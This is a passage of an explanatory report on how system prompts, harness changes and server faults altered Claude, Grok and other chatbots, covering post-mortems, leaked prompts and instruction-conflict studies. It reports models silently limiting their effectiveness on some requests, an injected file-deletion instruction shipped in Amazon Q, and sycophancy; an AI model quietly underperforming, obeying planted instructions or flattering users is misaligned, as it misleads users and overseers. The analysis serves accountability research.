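Claude Code's prompts also contained other instructions that favored brevity. On April 2, two weeks before the length limit went live, a programmer who goes by roman01la published *Claude Code Prompt Patcher*, a tool for editing those prompts. He counted 15 to 20 instructions to be minimal and only three or four to be thorough (roman01la, 2026). This is one user's count, and it depends on what he considered an instruction to be minimal. But a new length limit would have had a different effect in such a prompt than in one that otherwise encouraged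 thoroughness.

### Whether the instruction outlived the fix

InfoQ reported that a Reddit user had "independently confirmed" that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The evidence in the article does not support this claim, which would seriously damage the post-mortem's credibility if true.

The Reddit user complained about instructions to be "short and concise", not to narrate deliberation and not to re-read files. None of these is the line that set limits of 25 and 100 words. *Claude Code system prompts*, a collection that the software company Piebald extracts from each release, shows that Claude Code had other instructions about brevity. Its list for April 17 includes one entry that asks for short and concise responses and another that asks for brief updates during tool use. The user had probably found old instructions that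 Anthropic never promised to remove. Comparing Piebald's copies from before and after April 20 could show whether this is right.

InfoQ also argued that the user's workaround, a script that intervened before Claude edited files, confirmed Anthropic's diagnosis because it improved the results. This is weak evidence because the script targeted several habits at once, including Claude's failure to re-read its sources, and the article reports no comparison of results with and without it. Anthropic's page, last modified in October 2026, still gives April 20 as the date by which it had resolved all three problems.

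### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains a run of complaints from August and early September 2025. The company traced the problems to the servers and software that run its models, not to prompts.

The longest-lasting fault was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long conversations, which made the answers worse. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up questions tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

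On August 25 Anthropic introduced a settings error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in an answer. A user who asked a question in English could see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and programmers received code with obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault had been hidden by a workaround. Anthropic's engineers added it in December 2024, after the company noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable next token from the candidates. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, much as a code change had reactivated Grok's old instructions. The bug was in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which under some conditions returned completely wrong results.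 The same request might succeed once and fail the next time, and the outcome could depend on something as irrelevant as whether a debugging tool was running.

Anthropic had tested its changes and tried them on a small share of traffic first. The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its score barely changes. Privacy rules also slowed the engineers, because they limit when staff may read conversations that users haven't reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with a seemingly routine change in traffic that day.

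Anthropic was franker in the post-mortem than in its earlier notices. On September 9 Willison (2025) quoted the company's status page, where Anthropic had described the routing error as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with an increase from August 29. That is true of the period as a whole, but eight days later Anthropic disclosed that the share had peaked at 16% and that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in those weeks had at least one message routed to the wrong kind of server. A low error rate can affect many users because each of them sends many requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

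### What Anthropic promised

In September 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing of the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating users' reports. Seven months later it again explained that it had struggled to distinguish complaints from normal variation and that its evaluations had not reproduced the problem at first.

Anthropic may still have kept its promises. Its new evaluations were meant to distinguish working installations of a model from broken ones. In the spring of 2026, the servers worked properly and the fault was in the harness, which a test doesn't cover if it sends requests directly to the model. xAI's promise to review prompt edits had left a similar gap.

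The promises of April 2026 were closer to the cause. Anthropic said that it would

- run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and go on measuring the effect of individual lines;
- restrict instructions written for one model to that model, which would have spared users of Opus 4.6 the length limit;
- release any change that might cost intelligence gradually, after a waiting period and more tests;
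- have more of its staff use exactly the version that the public gets;
- use new tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

It also reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

Some outside information about what happened next comes from a public conversation about Claude Code, whose transcript Willison published in July 2026. According to his summary, new features go to Anthropic's employees first and reach the public only if the employees keep using them. That is sensible, but it means staff still spend part of their time on a version that customers don't have. People still reviewed critical changes, while the team relied increasingly on automated review for the product's outer layers.

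Anthropic has since removed most of the prompt that caused the trouble. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic as saying that the newer Fable 5 models "want a smaller system prompt". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* advises against giving the new models examples of how to use a tool, because the examples narrow what they try. Neither source gives the April failures as the reason. A shorter prompt has fewer instructions that can interact, but rewriting that much of it is itself a large deployment change.

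### Shorter accounts from other companies

The day after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the router, which chooses the model that answers each request, had been out of service for part of launch day. He said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was, and that OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose among models. The explanation is credible, because hard questions get worse answers when the router fails to send them to the slower reasoning model. But Altman did not say when the outage began or ended, or what share of requests it affected. He also announced the repair and the design change together, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many of the bad answers came from the outage and how many came from the router working as planned.

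DPD, a parcel delivery company, gave an even shorter explanation. In January 2024, a British customer who could not find out where his parcel was persuaded the company's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was. DPD said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and it switched off the AI part of the chatbot. The timing makes the update a plausible cause, but DPD did not disclose whether the update had changed the model, the instructions or a filter. The customer had also asked for the swearing and the poem, so without a record of how the chatbot answered such requests before the update, the statement does not establish that the update caused the failure.

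In July 2025, an outsider added an instruction to delete files and cloud resources to Amazon's Q extension, an AI assistant for programmers, and Amazon shipped the altered version to customers. Amazon replaced the release and said that a mistake in the added code had kept it from running and that no customer had lost anything. This was clearly an unauthorized change, and the evidence is unusually good because the extension's source code was public and others could read the instruction. It is unknown whether the model would have followed the instruction had the code run.

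GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 contrasts with these cases because OpenAI eventually traced it to training. OpenAI first tried to fix it by editing the system prompt, so anyone who knew only about that edit would have counted it as a prompt failure. Companies still use instructions to suppress habits that may well come from training. In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a line from OpenAI's programming tool Codex that forbade GPT-5.5 to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant, presumably because the model had been bringing them up. Flattery has also persisted. According to Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*, OpenAI altered GPT-6 in October 2026 to make it less flattering for users on the free and cheapest plans. The article does not specify what OpenAI altered, so it does not help identify the cause.

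### How far to trust a company's account

Only someone inside Anthropic could have connected sessions that lost earlier context with usage limits that ran out too fast, since the complaints would have looked unrelated from outside. Nor could an outsider have discovered that a workaround from 2024 had been hiding a bug. The company also admitted that it chose the wrong default and repeatedly missed a bug in review, and these admissions are more believable than excuses because they reflect badly on the company.

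Outside analysis supports parts of Anthropic's account. Stella Laurenzo, a programmer, analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code straight away instead of studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ judged that these symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic gave, though the post-mortem does not confirm every claim she made. Any developer could also have checked Anthropic's statement that the API was unaffected by sending the same tasks to the model directly.

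Anthropic said it deleted old reasoning mainly to reduce delay, and it also mentioned users' costs. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company simply wanted to spend less on idle sessions. The Decoder pointed to a general shortage of computing power, and Anthropic told Fortune that computing power was "a constraint across the entire industry". Outsiders cannot tell which of these motives mattered, because reducing delay, users' costs or Anthropic's own costs would each have been a reason to make the same change.

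Companies also choose what to leave out of their post-mortems. The April post-mortem doesn't give the share of users affected, although the 2025 one does. It also doesn't discuss a complaint on Reddit that Claude Code was handing more work than users expected to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and showing this only in detailed logs. One commenter said that someone at the keyboard easily notices a drop in quality, but in an automated process it can go unnoticed until several steps later. Anthropic may have had a good answer to the complaint, but outsiders could not look for it in an official copy of Claude Code's instructions. Anthropic publishes the prompts of its Claude apps but not those of Claude Code, which Willison (2026) regretted in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*.

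Companies also don't have to write a post-mortem at all. In April 2026 a user of a Google programming tool reported in a post on Google's developer forum, *Latest update broke output limits, confirmed by downgrade*, that the latest version kept hitting its output limit on substantial tasks. The user said that going back to the previous version fixed the problem and updating again brought it back, so they went back once more. For that user's tasks, this restore-and-compare test, run with the same model and prompts, is stronger evidence than DPD's statement. Google does not appear to have published an explanation. In August, several users of Google's Antigravity reported that it was repeating the same boilerplate at every tool call. A Google staff member replied in the thread *"Tool Specificity" spam bug* that the company had been unable to reproduce the problem.

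The published accounts are a biased sample of failures, because they come mostly from cases in which users complained loudly and the company found a cause that it could fix and was willing to describe. The Decoder concluded from the Claude cases that what users take for a decline in the model "often" turns out to be a change in the software around it. That may be right, but companies that find no cause, or prefer not to discuss what they found, don't publish post-mortems.

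General assurances deserve the most caution. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." In June it disclosed, in the system card published with its Fable and Mythos models, that the models would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit their own effectiveness without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic told Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible (Willison, 2026). The safeguard covered one kind of request and Anthropic had disclosed it, though not prominently, so it does not prove that the April statement was false when Anthropic made it. But a developer whose request triggered the safeguard would have received a worse answer and been unable to tell whether a bug had caused it.

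## What repeated testing and published prompts reveal

Companies do not publish a post-mortem for every change, but outsiders can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly over months and record when its answers shift. They can also read the system prompts that Anthropic and xAI publish. A shift in the answers shows that something changed but not what, and a published prompt may be only part of the text the model receives.

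### One question over four months

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) tested how chatbots judge a pseudo-scientific argument about ethnicity. The idea came from a conversation with Grok on X about extending an EU student exchange programme to North Africa. Grok brought up "native interests" and later cited Frank Salter, an ethnonationalist writer whose theory mainstream evolutionary biologists reject.

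The researchers asked each chatbot to rate three statements from 0 (completely unreliable) to 100 (fully supported by scientific consensus) and to reply with only a number. One was a textbook description of natural selection. Another falsely claimed that parents who build strong muscles will have children born with stronger muscles. The third imitated Salter. It began with mainstream ideas about why animals help their relatives, extended them to whole populations, and concluded that migration and mixing create pressure for institutions that keep populations distinct.

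The tests covered Claude, Gemini, Grok and OpenAI's GPT models in four rounds between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers sent each statement 20 to 30 times through the API at temperature zero, which makes a model favour the most probable continuation. They also typed the statements into the companies' free websites, starting a new chat each time. In every round, the chatbots gave natural selection average scores of 95 to 100 and the claim about muscles 0 to 5, so general ignorance of biology cannot explain their scores for the Salter statement.

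Grok's average scores for that statement changed sharply. Where the paper reports the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied, it appears in brackets.

| Round | Version of Grok | Website | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 to November 3 | Grok 4 | 33.2 (30.6) | 24.8 |
| November 8 to 11 | Grok 4 | 71.0 (2.0) | 24.8 |
| November 23 to 24 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 (1.1) |
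| February 14 to 15 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 (14.4) | 75.0 (1.6) |

### A new prompt or a different model

The change on the website in early November was almost certainly real. The answers ranged from 10 to 92 in the first round, but all fell between 70 and 75 in the second. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, even with a small number of runs. The cause was probably specific to the website, because the API score stayed the same. The paper's abstract says the change happened overnight, but the two rounds were five days apart, so the tests can't date it that precisely.

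Scarso and colleagues call the change a silent patch and say they do not know how or why xAI made it. Their only clue is that on November 7 Elon Musk retweeted a post that cited internal xAI sources about an update to Grok's system prompts. The date fits, but this is third-hand evidence, and the researchers did not see the prompt from before or after the change.

A change in routing would explain the numbers at least as well. When the researchers tested more models through the API in late November, Grok 4 Fast, a quicker version, gave the Salter statement 70 in all 20 runs. Grok 4 averaged 24.2, with answers between 15 and 40. If xAI had started sending the website's free users to Grok 4 Fast without telling them, the average would have moved to about 70 and the spread would have almost disappeared, which is what happened. An early, unannounced switch to Grok 4.1 Fast would have produced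 much the same results.

Routing alone does not explain the highest answer in the first round, 92, which was higher than any answer a Grok model gave through the API in late November. The website may have used a higher temperature or searched the web before answering, and either could have made its answers more erratic.

A new prompt and a new route would both be deployment changes. If xAI changed the prompt, its wording made the same model rate a false claim much more highly. If xAI changed the routing, each model's judgement stayed the same, but users got a different model. Sending the website's new prompt to Grok 4 through the API would help show which happened. A score near 70 would show that the prompt could have caused the change, while a score near 25 would make routing more likely. The New York Times had used this method with Grok's earlier prompts, but Scarso and colleagues do not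 report trying it.

A model may receive instructions from its company even when accessed through an API. *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's regular assessment of AI companies, lists the prompts that xAI has published, including text that xAI inserts before API requests.

### The gap in February

By February, Grok seemed to give opposite verdicts through the API (75.0) and on the website (an average of 5.5). Thirteen of the 15 website answers were 0 and the others were 40 and 42, so the average matches none of them. In one run Grok wrote 40 and then added a 0.

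Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown, partly because two slower versions on the same website gave moderate scores, averaging 19.0 and 33.7, and never answered 0. But a general breakdown should also have spoiled the scores for natural selection, and those were unaffected. The zeros may instead have been a blunt rejection of this particular claim, perhaps because of a new instruction or filter. A score of 0 is also a better answer for pseudo-science than the API's 75.

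Other chatbots showed smaller gaps or none. In February, Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on its website, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored within two points of their API results on their websites. Claude Opus 4.1 showed the clearest contrast outside Grok in November. It answered 25 every time through the API, but on the website it refused to give a number in all 15 runs, explaining that a score would lend the claim scientific credibility. An intermediary can also affect the results. The researchers stopped using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, after its scores differed from those of direct requests by up to 10 points.

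The paper concludes that a chatbot's stance on such claims is an effect of how a company deploys it rather than a property of the model, but its own API results show that the model also matters a great deal. Given the same request at the same temperature in November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored the statement at 15, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored it at almost 75. The study also used only one pseudo-scientific statement and required an answer with just a number, so a different claim or a request for an explanation might have produced a different pattern.

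### What system prompts contain

Repeated testing would tell outsiders more if they could see the instructions in use in each round. Patsakis and colleagues studied 407 system prompts, taken from four public collections in June and July 2026, which give an idea of what such instructions look like. Only 31 were official texts, all from Anthropic. The rest were leaks or reconstructions of prompts from Anthropic and 61 other companies.

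Most of the text is practical. A program that sorted paragraphs by their vocabulary assigned 58% of the words to tools and procedures, such as how to run a search or edit a file, 12% to formatting and style, and about 5% to safety. Among lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 concerned the use of tools and 56 concerned harmful content. These counts don't measure importance, since a short safety rule can matter more than a page about file formats.

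The sorting program was crude. It put each paragraph into only one category, and in a check of 48 paragraphs it got 35 right. The check was also automated, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Companies also rewrite their prompts heavily. Across 12 official releases for Claude's Sonnet models, Anthropic added or removed a combined average of 1,319 words from one release to the next. The average for its Opus models was 1,424. A replaced word counts twice, but the changes are still large for prompts that are now about 3,000 words long.

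A series of leaked Claude prompts seemed to change by 15,049 words from one leak to the next. Patsakis and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a record of Anthropic's editing. One leak may include the instructions for a web search tool and the next may omit them, because the people who extracted the prompts had different features switched on or recovered only part of the text. Two leaks can therefore differ even if Anthropic did not change the deployed prompt.

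Long prompts that several people edit can collect conflicting instructions. In 286 of the 407 files, the researchers found some wording in favor of brevity and some in favor of length or thoroughness. In 85 files, they found wording both for and against asking the user clarifying questions. The search only established that both kinds of wording appeared somewhere in the same file. Instructions to keep answers short in conversation and thorough in reports are consistent, so the number of real contradictions must be lower. But real contradictions can magnify the effect of a new line, as may have happened with Claude Code's length limit.

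Prompts also go out of date when they mention dates, web addresses or the names of current models. The worst case in the collection was a prompt for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, with 34,900 words and 922 such references. Most were repetitions, with only 15 different names across 753 mentions of models. Repetition makes maintenance harder because an editor who updates a name has to change it everywhere it appears. The study did not test whether the outdated or conflicting wording had changed any chatbot's behaviour.

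### Published and leaked versions of Claude's prompt

Patsakis and colleagues could compare Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked one for five Claude models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. The last column below shows how much of the published text, measured in five-word sequences, also appeared in the leak.

| Model | Published (words) | Leaked (words) | Published text found in the leak |
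|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |

The extra text in the leaked prompts mostly explains how to use tools. On average, safety took up 34.5% of the words in the published prompts and 8.9% in the leaked ones. The leaked prompts still contain more text about safety, about 1,800 words (8.9% of 20,215) compared with about 1,060 (34.5% of 3,080). But someone who read only the published versions would think safety was a much larger share of Claude's instructions than it seems to be.

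The overlap makes it likely that the leaks contain real instructions, but it does not show that the rest of the text is authentic, because anyone could have copied the published part from Anthropic's website. The result also covers only one company. In the small accuracy check, the sorting program correctly sorted only four of six paragraphs in each of the two categories that matter most here, tools and safety.

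The evidence that Anthropic sends Claude more than it publishes is much stronger than the evidence for exactly how much more. Anthropic describes the published text as the "core" system prompt, and Willison pointed out in May 2025 that it left out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

### What outsiders can check

A published prompt can explain behaviour that would otherwise look like a fault in the model. Anthropic, for example, uses its prompt for Claude Opus 5 to instruct the model to say it does not know the answer to questions about message limits or prices, and to refer the user to a support page. A user who had not seen the prompt might think that Anthropic had forgotten to train Claude on its own products.

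Dated versions also let outsiders see when a company changed an instruction. In September 2026 Willison compared the prompts for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and found a long new passage that forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics or draw well-known characters. Two music publishers had sued Anthropic over lyrics within days of the change, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces excerpts from xAI's public record of edits to Grok's prompt in a single week of July 2025 to show how quickly such instructions can change.

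Users can then test whether a published line is in use. The new passage in Claude's prompt includes a sample request for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and a sample reply in which Claude recognises Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent Claude the same request and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. This is strong evidence that the model had received at least that part of the published text.

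Developers can also send a published prompt to the same model through the API. This could help explain why Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the Salter statement on the website. If the model also refused through the API with the website's published prompt, that prompt alone would be enough to cause the refusals. If it still answered 25, the cause would more likely be a filter, another setting or the unpublished part of the prompt.

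Comparing published prompts across versions can also mislead, because part of the prompt is unpublished. Fable 5's prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, and Willison found no mention of this in the prompt for Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have moved and rewritten the rule rather than dropped it. When Willison asked Fable 5.1, its reply described detailed rules for ending a conversation and attributed them to another block of text, which the harness adds after the core prompt. That reply is weak evidence on its own, but it fits Anthropic's statement that it publishes only the core prompt.

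### Why a public file cannot prove what is running

The system prompt a company publishes is a copy of the one its chatbot uses. If the company updates the copy by hand, the copy can be late or incomplete without affecting the chatbot, as xAI's was in July 2025. Visitors to the site see only the copy, so they cannot tell an honest mistake from a deliberate omission.

Even an accurate published prompt file differs slightly from the text the model receives. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a software project directory, describes xAI's files as templates with placeholders and conditions that a program resolves when a user sends a message. The software around the model can then add more text, and a company can test different prompts on different groups of users.

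Asking the chatbot to recite its prompt and comparing the result with the published file is not a reliable check either, because a chatbot with web access can recite a public file while running on different instructions. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, reported that it refused to show its prompt. Another user got it to recite some text. Willison first took the refusal for a deliberate policy, but then added that it might have been a display fault, and that the recited text might have been ordinary Grok's published prompt, which Heavy could have found by searching the web.

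These limits apply to the November change in Grok's scores. Someone could compare the versions of xAI's published prompt file from before and after November 7. A relevant new line would be worth testing through the API. An unchanged file would reveal little about the cause, because xAI might have changed the routing, edited an unpublished part of the prompt, or not yet updated the file.

### Current practice

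Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. According to Willison, it now gives each model its own page with dated versions. The page for Haiku 4.5, for example, has the original prompt from October 2025 and a revision from January 2026. Anthropic says it revises the prompts to improve Claude's responses but doesn't explain individual changes, so readers have to guess the reasons for them.

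xAI describes its public collection as the prompts for the Grok assistant and for the bot on X. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and a feature that explains posts, as well as the text inserted into API requests. This covers more kinds of product than Anthropic does, and SourcePulse still listed the collection about a year after xAI created it. But the institute's statement that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts was too generous, given what had been missing in July.

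The same assessment found that OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese company Z.ai had disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour do not reproduce the instructions that ChatGPT receives. Anthropic's was still the only dated official archive of system prompts in the collections that Patsakis and colleagues searched in the summer of 2026.

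Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses whether a company discloses the prompts it actually uses, their history and the reasons for their design, which is a higher standard than posting a file. The institute said it could not independently verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire for this edition, though it had answered it for earlier ones.

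### What users want to know

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts, most of them from small custom versions of ChatGPT, and sorted their contents into seven topics, such as the chatbot's role, its style and its safety rules. They then recruited 109 adults from 19 countries through the research platform Prolific and surveyed them about disclosure. All had used conversational AI, and more than half lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. In the survey, the researchers explained what system prompts are and showed real examples from Grok and Claude.

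Only 12% of participants did not know that system prompts existed. When asked whether they wanted insight into them, 68% said yes, 21% said it depended on the situation, and 11% said no. Those who said it depended often mentioned legal, medical or financial advice. One wanted to see the prompt when a chatbot refused an innocent request.

Participants disagreed about how much of the prompt to disclose. Across all the situations they chose, the full prompt was the most popular option, at 27%, followed by a summary at 23%. Among those who wanted the information in the settings menu, 47% chose the full text, while people opening a new chat more often preferred a summary. When participants could pick topics, they most often chose safety rules and the quality of answers. They chose tools and operation least often, at 8%, although most of the unpublished text in Claude's prompts seems to be about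 them.

The most popular point for disclosure was the first use of a chatbot, at 60%, followed by the settings menu and system updates, both at 55%. With a notice at each update, Grok's users would have known in November 2025 that something had changed, instead of having to infer it from the chatbot's answers.

Many participants wanted disclosure even though they saw its risks. When asked about general arguments against disclosure, 73% accepted that attackers could use a published prompt to get around safeguards, and 57% accepted that it could help people misuse the system. Although 79% wanted some influence over the prompt's instructions, only 8% wanted to edit them freely.

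These figures probably overstate the demand. The survey took about 40 minutes and covered the benefits and risks of system prompts at length before the question about disclosure, and participants gave up nothing by saying yes. Few users may open a prompt of 3,000 words, let alone 20,000. Users could still benefit if journalists and researchers read the prompts for them, as Willison does with Claude's. Neumann and colleagues also warn that models do not always follow their system prompts, so readers may not be able to predict how a chatbot will behave even from the complete text.

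## What experiments show about changing a system prompt

xAI's ablations of Grok's old instructions and Anthropic's finding of a 3% drop from one line came with few published details. Academic researchers run similar tests through APIs or on models that anyone can download. They publish their methods and figures, although, as in the experiments with diversity instructions for image models, they mostly test wording of their own and not the text behind a public failure.

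### The effect of a small edit

Adding one sentence to a system prompt can have a large effect or very little. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues put a formatting rule, such as writing at least ten sentences, in the system prompt, and put a task and the opposite rule in the user's message. They then added a statement to the system prompt that the model must always follow the system prompt's rule. In 1,200 test cases, GPT-4o obeyed the system prompt 47.0% of the time without the addition and 63.8% with it. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters rose from 14.2% to 31.7%, but a Qwen model rose only from 10.1% to 11.8%.

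The effect of the addition also depended on the surrounding text. When the researchers expanded the same prompts with realistic detail, the addition raised GPT-4o's rate only from 35.8% to 40.7%. A company that tests a new line in a short trial prompt may therefore get a different result in its real prompt.

Models can also fail because a system prompt contains too many rules. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between one and 20 rules to the prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring certain words in certain situations. Although the rules did not conflict and the test messages did not try to trick the models, the pass rates of all five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. These models are now old, but the prompts the researchers collected from public chatbots already contained about five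 such rules on average.

Mu and colleagues also found that a list of banned words made their other tests harder for a small Llama model. This is weaker evidence that one instruction disrupts another. The researchers checked the answers for the banned words, so the model could fail a test by using one even if it followed the older instructions as well as before.

The most extreme sensitivity to wording appears in experiments that changed the user's question rather than the system prompt. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 often denied correct sums and then gave the same sum as the right answer. They tried dozens of phrasings, 20 times each. Haiku denied the sum every time when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?", although the two questions mean the same thing. *Chunky Post-Training* attributes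 such habits to accidental patterns in training data, which suggests that a harmless-looking line in a system prompt could trigger a habit that the prompt's writer doesn't know about.

### Which instruction wins

In tests by Geng and colleagues, six models usually did not follow the system prompt when it conflicted with the user's request. The models followed a single rule 74.8% to 90.8% of the time, but when two rules conflicted, they followed the one in the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, averaged over several ways of writing the prompts. In the basic version of the test, they mentioned the conflict in only 0.1% to 20.3% of answers, so most users would not have known that the model was disregarding an instruction.

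Tests from 2026 had more mixed results. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of conflicting rules, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Each model followed the rules at least 94% of the time when given them one at a time. When the rules conflicted, the least obedient model followed the system prompt 10% of the time and the most obedient 96%. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations and found that they followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time on average.

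The obedience rates of under half and 85% are not directly comparable, because the tests differ. McCauley and colleagues included explicit prohibitions, and their stricter system prompts also had an instruction to ignore attempts to override them. The other two studies used mostly harmless preferences about format and style, where a model might reasonably do as the user asks. But some of the improvement is probably real. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters followed the system prompt about 10% of the time in both of these studies, which suggests that they are about equally hard, but several newer models did far better in the second.

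Obedience also depends on the kind of rule. McCauley and colleagues found that in direct conflicts with users, models were least likely to obey rules about which tools they may use. Some of their tests also create a conflict that the user never mentions. For example, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for "a couple of examples". The visitor with the dog at the imaginary library faced a similar conflict.

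Changing only the model can also change how the same conflict ends. Balp-Straffon and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama while it wrote its answers, without changing the prompts. Across four kinds of conflict, the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt rose from 13% to 53%. This is direct evidence that a model's response to an instruction depends on the model as well as the wording, as in the library's comparison of models A and B.

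All three studies tested conflicts between the system prompt and the user. None tested two conflicting lines within one system prompt, although Patsakis and colleagues found wording that called for both brevity and thoroughness in most of the prompts they collected. Ranking operators above users cannot resolve such a conflict, because both lines come from the operator.

### Whether placement matters

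In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann, Zafar and colleagues studied whether a fact about the user has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They told six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists or Christians, and asked for descriptions of all 50. Software scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across all the user groups, then averaged these gaps.

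The average gap was larger with the system prompt for five of the six models. The difference ranged from −0.003 for GPT-4o mini to 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo" when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but that they draw on ideas from left and right when the user gave the same information.

However, the researchers changed the wording along with the placement. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the identity, while the system prompt identified the user and also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction alone could explain why Claude took a socialist's view of centrists. The study shows that the two changes together increased bias, but it does not isolate the effect of placement. The combined effect still matters for any product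 that stores facts about its users and tells the model to personalise its answers.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues isolated the effect of moving a rule to the system prompt by using the same pair of rules twice. One version had both rules in the user's message, and the other moved one of them to the system prompt. The table shows how much more or less often the models followed that rule after the move.

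| Model | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| Two Llama models | −26 and −29 |

Placement therefore matters for most of these models, but not always in the direction the operator wants. The software that formats text for Gemma-3-27B has no separate place for a system prompt and adds it to the user's message. Moving a rule into the system prompt thus changes very little, which probably explains that model's near-zero result.

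### Two results that seem to conflict

Murray and colleagues used an automated search to find ordinary questions that made models behave inappropriately, for instance by refusing a harmless request or writing code nobody had asked for. They reworded the most effective questions and sampled each version 100 times. Adding the system prompts Anthropic publishes for Claude made the failures much rarer but did not eliminate them.

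By contrast, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the general system prompt had no systematic effect on how often five models misused stored facts about a user. It compared prompts based on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and measured two kinds of failure. In one, a model brings up an irrelevant fact, such as warning someone about their fear of deep water when they ask for documentaries about the ocean. In the other, called sycophancy, it endorses a false belief that the user once expressed. GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate was 58% with all three prompts.

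But the same study found that memory instructions to use only relevant facts, and not to treat the user's beliefs as true, worked well against sycophancy in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sycophancy stayed high in the other three models.

| Study | Change to the system prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Claude's published prompt added | Far fewer unwanted behaviours, but some remained |
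| Pulipaka and colleagues | One general prompt swapped for another | No systematic effect on misuse of memories |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Specific rules about memory | Large improvement in two of five models |
| Geng and colleagues | One statement of priority added | From no effect to a gain of 17.5 points in obedience |

These results are compatible, because a general prompt of 3,000 words may have only one line, or none, that affects the behaviour being measured. Replacing the other lines can leave that behaviour unchanged, while editing the relevant line can change it a great deal. The length limit in Claude Code and the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's posts applied to almost every answer the products gave, so they could cause harm many times.

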